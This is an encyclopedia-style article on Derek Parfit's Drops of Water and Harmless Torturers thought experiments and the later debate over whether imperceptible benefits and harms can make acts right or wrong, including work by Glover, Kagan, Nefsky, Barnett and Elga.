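# Parfit's Drops of Water: Benefits Too Small to Notice

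## The water cart, the torturers and the mistake they are meant to expose

Drops of Water is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about people who can each benefit a very large number of others by a very small amount. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used it to attack the belief that effects too small for anyone to notice cannot make an act right or wrong. He paired it with a case about harm, the Harmless Torturers. Most people who meet the two cases agree about what the donors and the torturers ought to do, but have trouble explaining why.

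Both cases come from a chapter on situations in which many people could each give up something for the sake of everyone. In one everyday example, a person who drives to work instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but delays perhaps a thousand others by two seconds each, a total of more than half an hour. Every driver can reply that he makes no real difference to anybody. If the reply is sound, it undermines the reasons to contribute of both altruists and people who merely refuse to free-ride. The latter refuse to profit at the expense of others, but withholding a contribution that would benefit nobody is at nobody's expense. The question "What if everyone did that?" also loses its force, since a person can rationally want nobody to make useless contributions.

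The reply poses the greatest problem for act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft that revisits the same cases, Parfit (1988) distinguishes two versions of that standard. An act is objectively right if it will in fact produce the best possible outcome. It is subjectively right if it has the greatest expected goodness, with each possible effect weighted by its probability. If an act has a 50 per cent chance of saving twenty lives and a 20 per cent chance of causing five deaths, its expected goodness is half of twenty minus a fifth of five, or nine lives. In Drops of Water the donors know all the relevant facts, so the same acts are right by both standards, and an act consequentialist need only ask whether the outcome would be better if a particular donor added their pint.

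### A thousandth of a pint

A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand altruists have a pint of water each. They can pour their pints into a water cart, which somebody will drive to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint therefore gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, about half a millilitre.

Parfit stipulates that the water only relieves the pain of thirst and does nothing for the men's health. If their health were at stake, it would be easy to believe in a benefit or harm that nobody noticed at the time. A dose of radiation, for example, can give someone cancer years later, and the victim may never learn the cause, though the cancer itself is perceptible. Unnoticed relief of pain is harder to believe in. If a man could not possibly tell that his thirst hurts any less, it is tempting to say that nobody has relieved it. That thought is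 most plausible when the benefit is relief of suffering, so the case is the fairest test of the belief Parfit is attacking.

A man who would otherwise drink nothing might well notice his first half-millilitre, so the case should start after a hundred of the donors have poured. Every man is then sure of at least a tenth of a pint, and the question is whether he could notice one more thousandth. Parfit assumes that he could not. If he could, we can add donors and men in equal numbers until each man's share of a single pint is too small to perceive, as some fraction must be. With a million of each, a pint gives every man a millionth of a pint, while each donor still gives one pint and each man still drinks one if everybody pours.

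That leaves nine hundred donors with full pints. Parfit thinks each of them clearly ought to pour. He uses this verdict to test theories rather than deriving it from one, and much of his argument depends on it.

### Glover's bandits

The idea goes back to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch and eats it. A week later the bandits want to do it again but have begun to worry that it is wrong, so one of them suggests a different method. They tie up the villagers, whose bowls hold a hundred beans each, and every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunch and each bandit again eats a hundred beans, but each can now say that he took only one bean from any villager, a loss of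 pleasure too slight to detect.

Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold. Elections have an absolute threshold, because a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that does not tip the result has no effect on who holds office. Other outcomes change by degrees, and the only threshold is the smallest difference people can detect. His example is someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage and so keeps the whole community without electricity for perhaps a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody notices the loss, but it is real. For such cases he proposed a principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred acts to produce a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm rather than none.

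Glover was unsure how far the principle extends. Suppose only one person in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity, so the tiny losses never add up to one that anybody could detect. Glover was inclined to say that this person does no harm, and that whether an act is harmful can depend on what other people do. Parfit's donors differ because their drops clearly do add up.

The bandits rob people at gunpoint, which is wrong however little a bean is worth. Parfit removed the theft and the threats and made the act a gift instead of a harm. He also replaced the countable beans with a shared tank of water and a sensation that varies smoothly, so that nobody can trace a pint to a particular man or point to a missing item in anyone's bowl. In an endnote he credited Glover, saying that the bandits example had prompted the whole chapter, especially the Harmless Torturers.

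### Five mistakes, and two ways of not facing the last

Parfit called the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", and the mistakes are these:

1. People credit everyone who helps to produce a benefit with an equal share of the total.
2. They assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act matter, so that two gunmen who shoot a man at the same instant, either shot being enough to kill him, come out as having done nothing wrong.
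3. They ignore very small chances even where the stakes are huge or the risk recurs very many times, as if a reactor designer could neglect a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe in each of many components.
4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

Four years later Parfit withdrew the second charge, but he never withdrew the fifth. The Fifth Mistake is the belief that an act's imperceptible effects on other people cannot make it wrong or make it something a person ought to do. An effect counts as imperceptible "if none of these people could ever notice any difference". Someone who holds this belief can still condemn such an act on other grounds, such as a broken promise. But a donor at the water cart has made no promise, and it is hard to see what reason she could have to pour if the half-millilitres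 do not give her one.

It would be false to say that each donor gives one man one pint, though the description is natural because a thousand pints go in and a thousand men drink a pint each. If she had kept her water, no man would have gone without; each of the thousand would have drunk a thousandth of a pint less. Parfit insists that the only correct description of the effect of her act is the one that raised the problem, that she gives each man a thousandth of a pint.

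She might grant this and still claim credit for her share. She is one of a thousand donors who together relieve a thousand men, so she could count her share as equivalent to relieving one man completely. Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and tests it on a rescue. Water is rising in a mine shaft with a hundred men at the bottom. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to supply the weight. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten other lives elsewhere on his own. If all five stand on the platform, each has a one-fifth share in saving a hundred lives, which is twenty. That is more than ten, so on this view the fifth rescuer should join the others. The hundred men are then saved, but the ten other people die needlessly, since four rescuers were enough to work the lift.

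The view can be patched by having the fifth rescuer subtract whatever his joining takes from the others' shares. Without him the four would have saved twenty-five each, and with him they save twenty each, so he deducts four times five from his own twenty and gets zero. The patched view then correctly implies that he should save the ten instead. But suppose only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. His share on the platform is twenty-five, so the patched view implies that he should leave to save the fifty, while a hundred drown. To avoid this, he must also add the seventy-five lives that his presence enables the other three to save. His total is then a hundred, as is everyone else's, so the view no longer divides the lives saved into shares.

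The repairs leave a comparison between how people would fare if someone did one thing and how they would fare if he did the other, and the difference is what counts. The mine-shaft objection doesn't apply to Glover's hundredths, because he uses them only for harms that come in degrees, and a lift either rises or stays down. But the comparison is no help with the donor. If she kept her pint, each man would have half a millilitre less to drink, and none of them would notice.

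### The torturers

The companion case has two stages. In the first, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim is in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not notice the difference made by any single turn, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. Anyone who makes the Fifth Mistake must say that no single turn of the switch was wrong, and so that no torturer ever did anything wrong. Parfit calls this absurd, and here it is easy to avoid by adding up what each torturer did to his victim over the day.

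In the case of the Harmless Torturers, the torturers reorganise. Each now presses a button once, which turns the switch one notch on all thousand machines. There are still a million turns in total, and every victim still receives a thousand of them and suffers the same severe pain. But everything one torturer does to any one victim now adds up to a single turn, which the victim cannot feel.

The victims' mild pain at the start of the day serves the same purpose as the hundred pints already in the cart. Neither case starts from zero, where the first small change might be noticeable. Someone can doubt how strong the duty to help strangers is, and can regard a donor who drives off with her pint as merely less generous than the rest, but hardly anyone takes that attitude to torture. The torture case can therefore persuade people who are unmoved by the water cart, and it requires only the assumption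 that one should not join in making others suffer.

The torturers case is an imperfect test because torturers deserve blame for more than the pain each one adds. They are also to blame for their intentions and their choice of trade, among other things, and all of this may contribute to a reader's certainty that they act wrongly. Parfit came to see this as a defect and suggested the Harmless Polluters as a replacement. In a city like Los Angeles, many drivers neglect to repair the device that purifies their exhaust. Many people suffer from the dirty air, but no single driver makes it perceptibly worse for anyone. Intuitions about the polluters are weaker than intuitions about the torturers, which suggests that some of the original conviction came from these other features of torture.

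In the first printing of 1984, Parfit wrote that even if none of the Harmless Torturers harms anyone, each acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. In the corrected reprint of 1987, Parfit also changed this wording, saying only that they are "clearly acting wrongly". The weaker claim is enough for his argument against the Fifth Mistake.

### From Outcome 100 to Outcome 1000

An objector can still deny that every donor should pour. Suppose one of the thousand keeps her pint. The men drink slightly less but cannot tell the difference. The objector concludes that their thirst is no worse, so it is untrue that they benefit most when all thousand donors give. This objection relies on a principle about pain that Parfit labels (A): "Someone's pain cannot become imperceptibly better or worse." On this principle, if the sufferer could not notice a difference, the pain is equally bad.

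Most people who find (A) attractive will also accept a principle he labels (B), that "at least as bad as" is a transitive relation between pains. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. For example, if the flour is at least as heavy as the sugar, and the sugar is at least as heavy as the salt, then the flour is at least as heavy as the salt. The 1987 reprint extends (B) to "not worse than", but this doesn't affect the argument.

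Now name each outcome after the number of donors who pour. In Outcome 100 every man drinks a tenth of a pint. In Outcome 101 he drinks a thousandth of a pint more and cannot notice it, so by (A) his pain in Outcome 101 is at least as bad as in Outcome 100. A further donor pours, and by (A) again his pain in Outcome 102 is at least as bad as in Outcome 101. By (B), his pain in Outcome 102 is then at least as bad as in Outcome 100. The same two moves work for the next donor and the one after that. Writing P(n) for a man's pain in Outcome n, (A) supplies nine hundred links:

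P(101) is at least as bad as P(100)  
P(102) is at least as bad as P(101)  
…  
P(1000) is at least as bad as P(999)

and (B) joins them into one claim, that P(1000) is at least as bad as P(100). In Outcome 1000 each man drinks a whole pint. So a man in agonies of thirst gets no relief at all from drinking a pint instead of a tenth of one, which nobody can believe.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, you can keep going until a single grain counts as a heap. Parfit acknowledges the resemblance. His version has force because unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one. A man can miss every step from Outcome 100 to Outcome 1000 and still immediately tell those two outcomes apart. (A) ties the badness of pain to what he could notice between two outcomes, while (B) requires that if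 no single step makes the pain worse, all the steps together do not make it worse either. The two principles therefore conflict wherever unnoticeable steps add up to a large change.

If the steps are unnoticeable and a pint does relieve thirst, we must reject one of the principles. Parfit rejects (A), arguing that a man can mind his pain slightly less without noticing that he does. Each pint then slightly relieves every man's thirst, and a donor who does this for a thousand men may do as much good in total as one who fully relieves a single man's thirst. The torturer who presses his button likewise inflicts a large total of suffering, spread thinly over many victims. An act consequentialist can accept all this while considering only the effects of each single act.

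Anyone who keeps (A) must deny (B), and accept that none of the nine hundred pints makes any man's thirst less bad, although together they make it very much less bad. Parfit thinks the Fifth Mistake is still a mistake even then, because the donors ought to pour and the torturers ought to stop whether or not any single act changes anyone's pain. But the reason can no longer be the effect of a single pint. A donor might want to keep her water for washing. On (A), keeping it leaves the men's thirst no worse and makes her slightly better off, so an act consequentialist who looks only at her choice has to approve. The other eight hundred and ninety-nine can each reason the same way, and if they all do, the cart sets off with only a hundred pints in it. A defender of (A) has to look beyond single acts to explain what has gone wrong, as Parfit does with his principles about what the members of a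 group do together.

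## Can one drop leave a person's thirst exactly as bad as before?

Parfit rejects (A) because he thinks someone's pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if he minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People can be slightly wrong about how much they mind something. If a thirsty man sincerely reports no change at each of the nine hundred steps from Outcome 100 to Outcome 1000, and is slightly wrong every time, the small reliefs he fails to notice add up to the large relief that a pint obviously brings.

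Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, called this the Mistaken Pain Defense. Citing comments Parfit published in 1986, she reported that he had admitted misstating it, but she did not explain his mistake. Parfit gives up (A) to keep the principle that "at least as bad as" is transitive between pains. She objected by asking how anyone could find out whether the relation is transitive if sufferers can be wrong about their pains. We can check whether something is circular by comparing it with a standard circle, but we have no standard pain to compare other pains with.

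This is a fair worry about evidence, but transitivity is a claim about the pains themselves, not about reports of them. People often misjudge temperatures, yet "at least as hot as" is still transitive. The analogy is imperfect because we can check our judgements of temperature with a thermometer. A defender of (A) will say that there is no fact about pain beyond the sufferer's own judgement for him to get wrong.

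Shrader-Frechette preferred to keep (A) and describe the harm as a risk. A jolt of current that causes no extra pain can still move the victim closer to the point where the next jolt will hurt, and instruments can measure the change in his body even if he feels nothing. This account fits pesticides and radiation better than Parfit's water, which does nothing for the men's health. It also assumes that at some point one more jolt does hurt, which a defender of the Harmless Torturers denies.

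### An answer that has to change

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that there must be such a point. He partly agreed with (A), finding it hard to believe that pain could get worse without feeling worse, but he denied that every step could go unfelt. In his version of the torture case, there is one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain with no switches on and is in agony with all thousand on. Supposedly he can never tell the difference one switch makes, so 778 switches feel just like 777.

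Warren Quinn described a one-person version in a 1990 paper. His "self-torturer" wears a device that passes a current through his body, and he earns $10,000 each time he turns it up one notch, an increase too small to feel. Each notch seems worth the money, but he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to the start.

At setting 0, Kagan's victim would say that he is not in pain. If setting 1 feels exactly the same, he must give the same answer there, since a different answer would show that he had perceived a difference. If every setting feels exactly like the one before it, he must still say at setting 1,000 that he is not in pain. But he is in agony there and would certainly say that he is in pain. At least one setting must therefore feel different from the one before it.

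The change can be small. Kagan expected the victim to go from a confident no to a hesitant one, and then to mention mild discomfort that he wouldn't call pain. He might report discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next, a difference that would be very easy to overlook.

The argument also does not depend on a painless start, which matters because Parfit's men have already had a tenth of a pint. In his general version, Kagan asks the person whether he is in the first state of the series as opposed to the last. A thirsty man can say whether he feels as he would in Outcome 100 or Outcome 1000. His answer after a tenth of a pint differs from his answer after a whole pint, so somewhere in between, a single donor's pint changes his answer.

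Kagan accepted that the victim might be unable to tell two neighbouring settings apart, however long he compares them, but thought that he could detect the difference by comparing each with a third setting. Settings 66 and 67 may seem identical when the victim compares them with each other, yet 66 may feel like setting 0 while 67 does not. To anyone who still refuses to call this difference perceptible, Kagan was willing to say, following a suggestion by Caspar Hare, that the victim at least feels different at the two settings. This brings him very close to Parfit, who believed that a pain could change without the sufferer being able to notice.

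Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one step is felt. Kagan expected that many would be, but a particular torturer's switch may still make no felt difference, so he condemned the act because of the chance that it does.

### Vague boundaries

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. According to Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), she pointed out that the argument does not need the victim's reports. Without them, the argument is that setting 0 is painless, one more switch never turns a painless setting into a painful one, and so setting 1,000 is painless. This has the same form as the argument about the heap. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with that argument, and few would treat it as a quick proof that some single grain turns a non-heap into a heap. Nefsky objected that Kagan was treating his own sorites argument as a quick proof of the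 same kind, that the boundary of pain cannot be vague.

If the victim's reports are included again, his answer certainly changes at some setting. But Nefsky asked why his reports should be perfect indicators of his sensations. Someone who has to say yes or no while his pain rises by tiny degrees will switch his answer at some setting, and that setting need not feel any different from the one before it. She compared him to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while the voltage rises by a nanovolt, a billionth of a volt, at a time. Close to one kilovolt, the reading could jump at any moment. When it does, the cause is probably something in the meter or its surroundings rather than the last nanovolt.

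Nefsky's objections show that Kagan had not proved his conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, therefore asked what the main theories of vagueness imply about the torture machine:

- On the epistemic view, vague words have sharp boundaries and we simply don't know where they are. One particular switch puts the victim in pain, though nobody can say which.
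- Three-valued logic gives borderline statements a third value, "indefinite". There must then be a switch at which "the victim is in pain" goes from false to indefinite, and a later one at which it becomes true.
- Supervaluationism counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. However we make "in pain" precise, some switch separates the painless settings from the painful ones. So it is true that there is a boundary, even though it isn't true of any particular switch that the boundary lies there.

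All three support Kagan's claim that a boundary exists. But the boundary is where the words "in pain" start to apply, and the victim need not feel any difference when the machine crosses it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumed, the switch that crosses the boundary may do no harm.

Gunnemyr also doubts that comparison with a third setting must always work. It could be indeterminate whether setting 67 feels different from setting 0, indeterminate whether that is indeterminate, and so on without end. Then there might be no first setting that the victim can definitely tell apart from setting 0. This possibility is enough to block Kagan's proof, even if it is far-fetched, because Kagan claimed that a series of wholly unfelt steps is conceptually impossible.

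Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, gave a different response to Nefsky, arguing that vagueness is irrelevant because our descriptions are vague while the things that matter come in degrees. It may be vague when a fish population stops counting as healthy, but near that point every fish or every few fish that anglers take leaves the population a little less able to recover. In the same way, "in pain" may be vague although there is always a precise fact about how much a setting hurts. Chappell agreed that the last nanovolt need not be responsible for the jump in the meter's reading. But if we hold fixed whatever fluctuation occurred at that moment, there must be some minimum voltage at which the reading would have jumped, so without some nanovolt, perhaps an earlier one, it would not have jumped.

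That reply works better for the meter than for the victim. It shows that the change in the victim's answer depended on some particular switch, but Nefsky doubted that a change in his answer reveals a change in his sensation. Chappell gives a better argument in the comments under the post. Someone very bad at introspection could come to feel considerably more pain without reporting any change. He would still be feeling more pain, and it is hard to see why his poor introspection should make this unimportant. A commenter answered that a person might feel more pain without suffering more, because he doesn't mind the extra pain. On Parfit's own account of what makes pain worse, such an increase would not make the pain worse, so showing that sensations are finely graded does not show that every switch does harm.

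Chappell assumed that the world itself is never vague. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, starts from the opposite possibility, that there is no settled fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

### Ten thousand travellers on a staircase

In *No Free Lunch* (2018), Barnett avoids these disputes about reports and heaps. He argues against No Small Improvement, the claim that one drop more or less cannot make a person's suffering better or worse. If the claim is true, he argues, we can relieve a great deal of thirst without making anyone worse off, just by moving water around.

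Suppose 10,000 thirsty travellers share 5,000 pints of water, with 10,000 drops to the pint, in a way that relieves as much suffering as possible. Each canteen holds at most a pint, so at least 5,000 canteens contain some water. If No Small Improvement is true, taking one drop from each of these makes nobody suffer more, and it frees at least half a pint for someone who would benefit. This contradicts the assumption that the original distribution relieved as much suffering as possible. A defender of No Small Improvement can reply that suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best distribution, and Barnett accepted that this reply might avoid the contradiction.

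His other case, Staircase, rules it out. The travellers come to a staircase of 10,000 steps, and one traveller stands on each step, where there is a canteen. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint on step 10,000. Before anyone drinks, the traveller on step 1 suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step.

| Traveller who starts on | Drops before the move | Drops after the move | Change |
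|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 10,000 | +9,999 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Step 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 | −1 |

No Small Improvement implies that the 9,999 travellers who move down suffer exactly as much as they would have done. The one who moves up suffers far less, so the total suffering falls. Yet each step still has one traveller and the same canteens as before. If the travellers are all equally sensitive to thirst, the only change is who stands where. Gunnemyr adds that if they made the move 10,000 times, everyone would be back on their original step with their original water, yet No Small Improvement would imply that every move had reduced their total suffering.

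The argument needs one further assumption: if one person's suffering falls and nobody else's changes, the total falls. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, call this Pareto, and show that Barnett could have drawn a stronger conclusion from it. Imagine just three people, with 1, 2 and 3 drops, and pretend that one drop never makes a difference but two drops do. Rotate the amounts among them in the same way:

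(1, 2, 3) → (3, 1, 2) → (2, 3, 1) → (1, 2, 3)

At each arrow, one person gains two drops and suffers less, while the other two lose a drop each and suffer the same. Each distribution therefore contains less suffering than the one before it, and the last is identical to the first. If "contains less suffering than" is transitive, the first contains less suffering than itself. Barnett relied on the judgement that reshuffling the travellers cannot help, but this version needs only transitivity between outcomes.

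The rotation works for any three amounts. Suppose a man suffers equally with a small and a medium amount of water, and equally with a medium and a large amount, but less with the large amount than with the small. If three such people each get one of the amounts and then rotate them, the same circle appears. So equal suffering must be transitive for each person. It follows that if a hundred drops relieve a man's thirst at all, at least one of them makes a difference on its own. Carlson and colleagues thus derive a claim similar to (B), which Parfit had taken as a premise.

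Carlson and colleagues also consider a possible defense of No Small Improvement, on which a man's suffering with one more drop is incomparable with his suffering before, instead of equal to it. They find this hard to believe of two situations that differ only by a drop of water, since the usual examples of incomparability involve several competing considerations.

The more promising defence rejects Pareto. Barnett took for granted that a group cannot suffer more unless some member does, but the same does not seem to hold for other states of mind, such as understanding. Suppose Alice and Bob both understand the same three aspects of the university system. If Alice forgets one of them and learns a fourth, the two together understand more than they did, though neither understands more individually. Perhaps, then, the 9,999 travellers who move down suffer more as a group, by enough to cancel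 the gain of the one who moves up. In a 2022 reply to Barnett, Martin Montminy also contests Pareto and argues that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a tiny contribution makes any difference.

Rejecting Pareto in this way would not excuse a donor who keeps her pint. If her water reduces the suffering of the men as a group, she has a reason to pour it even if no individual man suffers less.

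Carlson and colleagues think No Small Improvement fails even without Barnett's assumption about groups. Let Dee and Ed be the only sufferers, and suppose that a hundred drops is the smallest amount that ever makes a difference to either. Say that they start with a hundred drops each:

| | Dee | Ed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After the first change | 200 | 1 |
| After the second change | 101 | 101 |

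In the first change, Dee gains a hundred drops and suffers less, while Ed loses 99 and suffers the same. In the second, Ed gains a hundred and suffers less, while Dee loses 99 and suffers the same. Each change seems to reduce suffering, yet together they give each person only one extra drop. If one person needs at least a hundred drops to suffer less, it is hard to believe that one drop each relieves two people. The defender cannot appeal to hidden group suffering, because only one person loses water in each change. Gunnemyr objects that this argument, like Kagan's, assumes that comparison with a third state always works.

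Barnett concluded that if a donor keeps her pint, the travellers will suffer more. Carlson and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. Refuting No Small Improvement shows only that at least one of the ten thousand drops makes a difference, so a donor whose pint supplies a different drop may relieve nobody. Parfit's belief that every pint slightly relieves every man's thirst needs further support from facts about how thirst works.

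### A lottery between settings

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) uses the idea behind Staircase but replaces the travellers with possible outcomes for one person, so he needs no principle about the suffering of groups.

A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine inflicts discomfort on a single victim at a level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim cannot distinguish neighbouring levels. Elga attacks the argument that you may raise your hand because doing so is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. The argument depends on two claims, No Threshold and Permissible. The first is that no level is worse than the one just below it. The second is that if only one person's well-being is at stake, and your act would leave that person no worse off whatever the circumstances,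 you may perform it.

Elga sets three premises against them:

- **Harm:** if it is permissible to subject the victim to one prospect rather than another, the prospect is not worse for him.
- **Worsen:** if we swap one possible outcome of a prospect for a much worse one that is just as likely, and change nothing else, the prospect becomes worse.
- **Endpoints:** level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

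Now let a fair lottery pick a whole number from 1 to 1,000. In the High lottery, the machine runs at the level drawn. In the Low lottery, it runs one level below. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Whichever number comes up, High puts the victim exactly one level above Low. By No Threshold, he is no worse off.
2. By Permissible, it is therefore permissible to subject him to High rather than Low.
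3. By Harm, High is not worse for him than Low.
4. But High gives him an equal chance of every level from 1 to 1,000, and Low an equal chance of every level from 0 to 999. Levels 1 to 999 are equally likely in both. The only difference is that High has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000 where Low has the same chance of level 0. By Endpoints and Worsen, High is worse.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other, so anyone who accepts the three premises must reject either No Threshold or Permissible. The case for raising your hand depends on both.

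Much depends on Worsen, which compares the lotteries' overall chances. Under No Threshold, we compare the lotteries one draw at a time, and the difference in each draw seems negligible. Elga supports Worsen by arguing that nobody should swap a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars for one with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort, whatever other prizes the two tickets share. This seems right even if we cannot put a number on how good those other prizes are, so Elga does not have to assume that discomfort is precisely measurable.

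The result does not show which of the two claims is false. Someone could keep No Threshold, give up Permissible, and accept that an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to leave its only possible victim worse off. The result also does not identify a level that is worse than its neighbour, and on some theories of vagueness that is true of no particular level. Elga leaves aside the person who admits that raising a hand might make a difference but thinks the chance is too small to matter.

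## Explaining the duty by what the group does together

If Barnett's argument works, some drops of water matter, but a particular donor cannot tell from it whether hers do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wanted to explain why she has a duty to give even if her drops don't matter. He based his explanation on what the donors do together, since people who deny that a single pint relieves anyone's thirst still agree that a thousand pints relieve a great deal of it.

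Parfit began with a principle he labelled C7, under which an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, someone can have a duty to do an act that benefits nobody because it is one of a set that together benefit people. His example was the two gunmen who fire at the same instant. On his definition, an act harms someone only if that person would have been harmed less without it. Neither gunman harms the victim in this sense, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. But together they kill him, so by C7 each acts wrongly.

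C7 establishes only that belonging to such a set can matter. To explain when a donor ought to pour, Parfit used a longer principle, C10, with five conditions. Take a donor who arrives when a hundred pints are already in the cart:

1. The best outcome is the one in which people benefit most. Nothing else is at stake in the desert, so this holds.
2. Each member of some group could act in a certain way. Each of the nine hundred remaining donors has a pint and could pour it.
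3. The group would benefit people if enough members acted in this way. Even a hundred pints give each man a tenth of a pint, which he can feel.
4. The group would benefit people most if every member acted in this way. The men supposedly get the most relief if all the pints go in.
5. Each member knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will act. The donor knows that a hundred already have.

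If all five hold, each member ought to act, so the donor ought to pour. None of the conditions concerns what her pint does on its own. C12 is the matching principle for harm. Each torturer acts wrongly by pressing his button if the torturers would cause the most suffering by all pressing, and he knows this and expects enough of the others to press.

### The torturer who works alone

Parfit, who believed in imperceptible harms, could also have said simply that each torturer adds a great deal of suffering in total. He was reluctant to rely on this because of a case he called the Single Torturer. One morning only one of the thousand torturers turns up for work. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as after five hundred turns of the switch. He presses his button, which changes each victim's pain exactly as the five hundred and first turn would on a normal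 day. He knows that no victim will notice, and that he is not part of a group whose acts together have a noticeable effect.

Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. Anyone who thinks the man does nothing wrong cannot condemn the torturers on an ordinary day for the suffering that each one adds, because the man adds just as much. They can still condemn the torturers as members of a group that inflicts severe pain. Parfit therefore recommended the appeal to groups as the less controversial explanation, even for people who shared his belief in imperceptible harms.

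### Who belongs to the group?

If one pint changes nothing, the men are no better off with a thousand pints than with 999. They then do not benefit most when everybody pours, so C10's fourth condition fails and the principle no longer implies that anyone ought to pour. The appeal to groups was supposed to work even in this case. Parfit noticed the parallel problem for the torturers but replied only that his claim needed a complicated qualification, which he left out.

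We might relax the condition to allow a tie for the greatest benefit. But then C10 has the wrong implication in another of Parfit's cases. The cart holds exactly a thousand pints and is full when you arrive with one more. The men would benefit from more than a pint each, but if you pour, a pint will overflow and run down a drain. You clearly have no reason to pour. Yet if all 1,001 of you poured, the men would get as much water as the cart can carry, so the relaxed principle implies that you should pour.

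The natural reply is that you would not belong to the group that helps the men, because your pint has no effect on how much they drink. But once you have poured, the same is true of every other donor, because if any one of the first thousand had stayed at home, your pint would have filled the gap.

Under C8, Parfit's general test for membership, the group is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm or benefit if they had all acted differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. The victim would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers. The test fails when more people act than are needed. Suppose five rescuers stand on the platform that needs four. The lift would have stayed down if any two of them had kept away, so each of the ten possible pairs counts as a smallest group.

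Parfit added C13 for such cases. Under this principle, you have no moral reason to join a group if you believe that it is too large, or would be if you joined. A group is too large if one or more members could have contributed nothing without reducing the benefit. This gives the right answer about the full cart. The first thousand donors still had good reason to pour if they did not know you were coming.

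But C13 defeats the original explanation. If one pint never makes any difference, any group of donors could lose a member without reducing the benefit, so every group is too large. According to Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Parfit admitted in 1986 that his further principles failed in this way. They exclude the acts he wanted them to cover, those that cannot make a difference by themselves.

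Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, tried to say who belongs to a harmful group without assuming that membership itself matters. He doubted that even the two gunmen together harm their victim on Parfit's definition. To test a single shot, we imagine that it wasn't fired and that everything else stayed the same. If we test the pair of shots in the same way, one gunman may still fire in the situation we imagine, and the victim still dies. Each gunman is connected to the death because he set off a process that would have caused it, which Petersson calls a causal tendency. Similarly, fishermen whose catches together destroy a stock of cod need not share a union or a plan. Each man's catch belongs to the set only because of its causal link to the collapse.

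This fits the case of the gunmen, since either bullet would have killed on its own, but one turn of a torturer's switch would not put anybody in agony. For the torturers, Petersson prefers to say that each turn physically changes the victim, and that this change can be a harm even if the victim cannot feel it. The group then consists of people whose individual acts each do some harm. Someone who denies that there are imperceptible harms will not accept that these acts do.

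### Parfit's change of mind

By his 1988 draft, Parfit had decided that we never need to appeal to what groups do. He had earlier thought that some cases required it, but he now handled them by asking what each person had reason to believe. If the gunmen fire independently, each has reason to think that his shot will kill, so each acts wrongly in the sense that matters for blame. If they planned the killing, each did wrong when he agreed to it, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot. The hardest case is a firing squad whose members have not plotted together but are each certain that the others will fire. Parfit could say only that they may deserve blame for their motives.

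Parfit argued similarly about coordination problems. Suppose two people would do best if both chose B, second best if both chose A, and badly if they chose differently. If both choose A, neither can improve matters by switching alone. In 1984 Parfit thought we must consider the two people together to see what went wrong. In 1988 he replied that each can predict that the other will aim for the obvious best outcome, and can choose B because of its expected effects.

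The case of the full cart also becomes easy to explain. Once the cart is full, your pint adds nothing to what the men drink, so you have no reason to pour it in. While there is still room, each pint gives every man a little more water, and Parfit thought this was enough reason to pour.

He then returned to the Single Torturer, replacing him with a torturer's innocent nephew so that professional guilt could not affect our judgement. The torturers are on holiday, and the uncle offers his nephew a turn on the machine. The machines are already half primed, as they would be on an ordinary day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle blames a short circuit caused by lightning and tells him not to worry. The nephew acts alone if the uncle is telling the truth and with other torturers if he is lying, but pressing the button does the same thing to the victims either way. Parfit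 thought the moral objection was the same too.

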